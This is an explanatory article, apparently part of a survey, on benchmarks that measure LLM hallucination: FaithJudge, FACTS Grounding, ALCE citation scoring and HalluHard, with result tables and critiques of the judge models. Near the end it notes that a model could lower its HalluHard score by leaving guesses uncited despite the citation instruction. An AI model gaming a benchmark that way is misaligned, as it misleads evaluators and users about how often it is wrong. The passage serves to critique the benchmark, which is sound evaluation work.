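Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to build a second leaderboard from the 72 FaithBench articles and 439 items from RAGTruth. They left out RAGTruth items for which none of the original responses contained a hallucination, so the remaining items are also harder than average. Unlike Vectara's main leaderboard, this one counts an invalid response, such as a failure to summarise, as a hallucination. The table gives rates for five models.

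| Model | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth data descriptions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.2% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 13.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 15.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% | 28.4% |

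Gemini 2.0 Flash's hallucination rate is more than four times as high for FaithBench summaries as for RAGTruth summaries, although the judge and the task are the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B have the same rate on FaithBench, but Llama's overall rate is nearly twice as high because it often made errors when describing structured data. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on which material the leaderboard includes and in what proportions.

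The choice of judge matters about as much. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same responses, including their own:

| Responses by | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The hallucination rate for o3-mini's responses ranges from 5.7% to 18.4% depending on the judge. The order of the models barely changes, so it deserves more trust than any of the percentages. Llama 4 Maverick ranks last under every judge, and the other two models swap places only when Gemini is the judge. The results show no sign that judges favour their own answers, but three models are too few to rule this out.

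Even the ordering is hard to validate. Across the ten FaithBench models, Tamber and colleagues found that FaithJudge put six of the 45 possible pairs in the opposite order from the human labels, while the HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. But the human labels and FaithJudge's ranking cover only the hard articles, while the HHEM leaderboard covers all of them, so some of its 16 reversals may be correct for that larger set. In Bao and colleagues' table, the leaderboard's order conflicts with the human one on only five pairs when all three labels count. The two papers pool annotators' labels differently, and the leaderboard may have changed in between, so a small change in procedure can apparently determine whether HHEM ranks models well or badly.

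### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's leaderboard, FACTS Grounding, addresses two of these weaknesses. It combines the verdicts of several language-model judges, originally GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to limit the effect of any judge that prefers its own output. It also checks that an answer is detailed enough to satisfy the user's request, so a model can't do well by writing one safe sentence, as it could on Vectara's leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a system that copied sentences from the article would avoid hallucinations altogether.

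Whether several judges are more accurate than one depends on the judges. In the FaithJudge experiments, adding weaker models to o3-mini lowered balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 84.0% to 80.2%. On the material for the new leaderboard, a vote among o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick outperformed o3-mini alone on three of four tasks. Tamber and colleagues still use a single judge to save computation.

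Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 examples, and an experimental version of its own Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 83.6%. Higher scores are better, but the remaining 16.4% isn't a hallucination rate, because an answer can also fail by not serving the request. Google, like Vectara, has a commercial interest in the results, and one of the original judges was a Google model.

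A second version of the test is now one of four parts of a wider suite. The other three test knowledge without a source, use of web search, and reading of images. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led the initial run with 68.8% across the whole suite, and that Kaggle, which hosts the leaderboard, keeps some examples private so that developers can't train on them. The drop in the leading score from 83.6% to 68.8% doesn't measure a decline in faithfulness, because the second figure also covers trivia, search and charts. Gemini 3 Pro's lead is also compatible with its 13.6% hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard, which gives no credit for world knowledge and counts adding it to a summary as an error.

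## Citations in multi-turn answers: HalluHard

When someone asks a chatbot a legal or medical question without supplying a document, there is no source to check the answer against unless the chatbot cites one. The cited work may not exist, or it may not support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built the *HalluHard* benchmark to measure both failures in multi-turn conversations.

In an example on *HalluHard*'s website, a chatbot says that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cites the paper that introduced it. The paper is real and the citation is accurate, but according to the paper, SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time.

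### Citation precision and recall

Earlier tests mostly had systems cite passages from a fixed collection, so the cited passage always existed and the test only had to check whether it supported the answer. AutoAIS automates the AIS protocol by replacing the annotators with an entailment model. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) used an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to check whether a Wikipedia paragraph entailed a question and its answer. *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024) explains that each answer gets 1 or 0 and a system's score is the average. *RARR* (2022) scored longer texts sentence by sentence, after a model had rewritten each sentence to make sense on its own.

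ALCE, a benchmark from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), scores the citations as well as the sentences. Citation recall is the share of sentences entailed by their cited passages, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. Suppose a system writes four sentences about George Harrison. Passage A gives his date of birth, and passage B gives the release date of "Wonderwall Music".

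| Sentence | Cited | Supported | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was born in February 1943 | A | yes | 1 of 1 |
| "Wonderwall Music" came out in November 1968 | A, B | yes | 1 of 2 |
| He was 25 at the time | A, B | yes | 2 of 2 |
| He recorded it in a week | B | no | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4 and precision is 4/6. Their harmonic mean, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) reports as citation F1, is 0.71.

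ALCE's automatic verdicts matched human annotations 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. When ALCE flagged a citation as irrelevant, annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time, because the entailment model cannot detect partial support. For example, if a third passage stated Harrison's age outright, ALCE could flag passage A as irrelevant to the third sentence, although many readers would want his date of birth cited.

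*ExpertQA* (2023) applied AutoAIS, which uses the NLI model from *TRUE*, to answers to experts' questions and found it similarly strict. Human judges usually agreed when AutoAIS accepted a claim, but it also rejected many claims that the judges accepted. The model needs evidence for every part of a claim, whereas people fill small gaps from what they already know.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding. Each conversation has three turns. After each of the first two answers, a second language model reads the whole conversation and writes the user's next question. In legal conversations, it is instructed to ask about something specific that a practitioner or student might want to know next. Because the follow-ups depend on the earlier answers, different models get different questions after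 the first turn.

In the legal conversations, a standing instruction requires the tested model to end every sentence that relies on an authority or outside fact with a citation. An extraction model then lists each claim with its citation, skipping expressions of uncertainty and sources that the answer merely lists. The benchmark draws five claims at random from each answer, or fewer if the answer contains fewer. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the three non-coding domains, which gives at most 1,500 claims per domain for each model.

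The judge, GPT-5-mini with reasoning switched on, searches the web repeatedly and reads the full text of what it finds, including PDFs. It first checks that the cited work exists and matches every detail in the citation, such as the year and page numbers. If so, it checks whether the work supports the whole claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated.

For code, the judge reads the whole response, because a function that looks invented in isolation may be defined a few lines earlier. It flags the response for any nonexistent package, wrong installation step or misused function. The evaluation includes all 200 coding conversations, or 600 responses per model.

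### How often people agree with the judge

Two annotators extracted and judged the claims in 10 answers to research questions. The extraction model found all 120 claims that both annotators had found, seven more valid claims that one or both had missed, and one that it should have left out. The automatic judge agreed with the annotators about 88% of the time. On whether a source supported a claim, its verdicts were closer to theirs than those of two other automatic judges. One of these, SAFE, often lacked context because it relied on search snippets. The two annotators agreed with each other more often than the judge agreed with them.

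One person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal cases and agreed with 94% of them on references and 86% on content. The reviewer assessed the judge's decisions rather than labelling the claims from scratch, which probably raised agreement. Fan and colleagues report no similar check for the medical or coding answers.

The judge sometimes rejected citations that a reader would accept. It failed a citation to a physics article because the last page was given as 644 instead of 645. It also found a real appeals court opinion but could not confirm the cited volume and page numbers, which were correct. A reference failure therefore doesn't always mean that the model invented a source.

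On content, the judge was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. In a trademark dispute over the name "Fish-Fri", it accepted a general rule about puns that the court's opinion doesn't state. It also rejected a chatbot's advice on helping students who struggle, which cited the psychologist Carol Dweck's work, because the chatbot's sample questions, such as "Can you draw a diagram?", weren't in her book. That rejection is defensible if the source must support every part of a claim.

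As with Vectara's checker, errors of this size distort the percentages, but they are unlikely to reverse large differences between models.

### Results with and without web search

The table gives hallucination rates for 10 of the 17 configurations in the paper. The models date from August to December 2025, so newer ones may do better.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
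| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 without thinking | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
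| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro's 61.9% is far above its 13.6% on Vectara's summaries, where the model was given the source, but the two figures also measure different things. HalluHard's average itself mixes two units, since the coding rate is a share of responses and the others are shares of claims. Excluding coding, Claude Opus 4.5 with search averages 30.6% and GPT-5.2 with search averages 45.7%, which nearly doubles the gap between them.

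Web search helped most with research and medical questions. In the legal domain, it cut Claude's rate by about 12 points, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly. That rise and Claude's small rise on coding could both be due to chance.

More reasoning lowered the hallucination rate for some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Fan and colleagues note that more reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more citations, which creates more chances for error. The number of different works GPT-5.2 cited rose from 647 to 920.

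### Invented references and unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues report reference and content failures separately for research questions. A claim with a failed reference normally fails on content too, so the two rates overlap. Subtracting reference failures from the total leaves the claims that cite a real work that doesn't support them.

| Model | All hallucinated claims | Reference failed | Real source, claim unsupported |
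|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| The same, with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| The same, with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the reference failures for both models, but only Claude made far fewer unsupported claims about real works. GPT-5.2's rate of such claims was 47.2% without search and 46.2% with it, which slightly understates its improvement because many more of its references were real with search. Among claims whose reference passed, the unsupported share fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude.

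The remaining errors are harder to catch because a user can detect an invented paper by looking up its title, but has to read a real one to check whether it supports the claim. Fan and colleagues note that the tested models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, so the models may have cited papers after seeing only a summary or snippet. The researchers also found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources far more often than GPT, which cited more research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read and report correctly.

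### Later turns

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns for legal, research and medical questions and fell for coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to narrower tasks, since a coding conversation might start with building a whole program and end with fixing one function. They suggest that rates rose in the other areas because models build on their own earlier mistakes, which stay in the conversation. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers.

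| Model | Incorrect references in the first answer | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 223 | 21 (9.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

Models repeat some of their bad references, but the counts are weak evidence that repetition causes the rise. GPT-5.2's 34 repeats are few compared with the roughly 1,000 claims sampled from its later answers. DeepSeek-Reasoner made the most errors in this table and repeated the smallest share of them. An early mistake could still cause later errors without reappearing as a reference, for instance if the model adopts a false premise and finds new citations for it.

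Another explanation is that the follow-up questions are more specific than the opening question, and specific facts are harder to recall and cite. A better test would be to correct the errors in a model's first answer, ask the same follow-up question, and compare the new answer with the one the model gives when the errors remain.

### Unreadable sources and hard questions

Some sources are behind paywalls or on sites that block automated readers. In legal cases, the judge is instructed to count a claim as not hallucinated if a technical problem stops it from opening the source, but as hallucinated if it can't find the cited work. The judge can therefore miss hallucinations when a page is blocked, and wrongly flag claims that cite real but obscure works. Gemini has no result with search because the judge could not open the links that Gemini's search tool returned.

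Claims without a citation mostly aren't counted, because the extraction model extracts claims that a cited source is supposed to support. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by leaving its guesses uncited, despite the instruction to cite them. Expressions of uncertainty don't count against it either.

C4DT's *HalluHard* entry, in a catalogue of research projects at the Swiss university EPFL, describes the benchmark as designed to make hallucinations as hard as possible to avoid. In everyday use, many questions are easier and few users demand a citation for every factual sentence, so a 30% rate on HalluHard is not an estimate of how often the same model is wrong there.

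Obscure facts seem to be a large part of the difficulty. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers, and others about things that don't exist, such as a mountain called Everbriar. In art and research, where they could compare the two, models guessed more often on questions about obscure works than on questions about invented ones, which they more often declined to answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure works because the training data contains a little information about them. The coding results fit this explanation. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its responses about Python and 63.3% of those about Scala, a much less widely used language.
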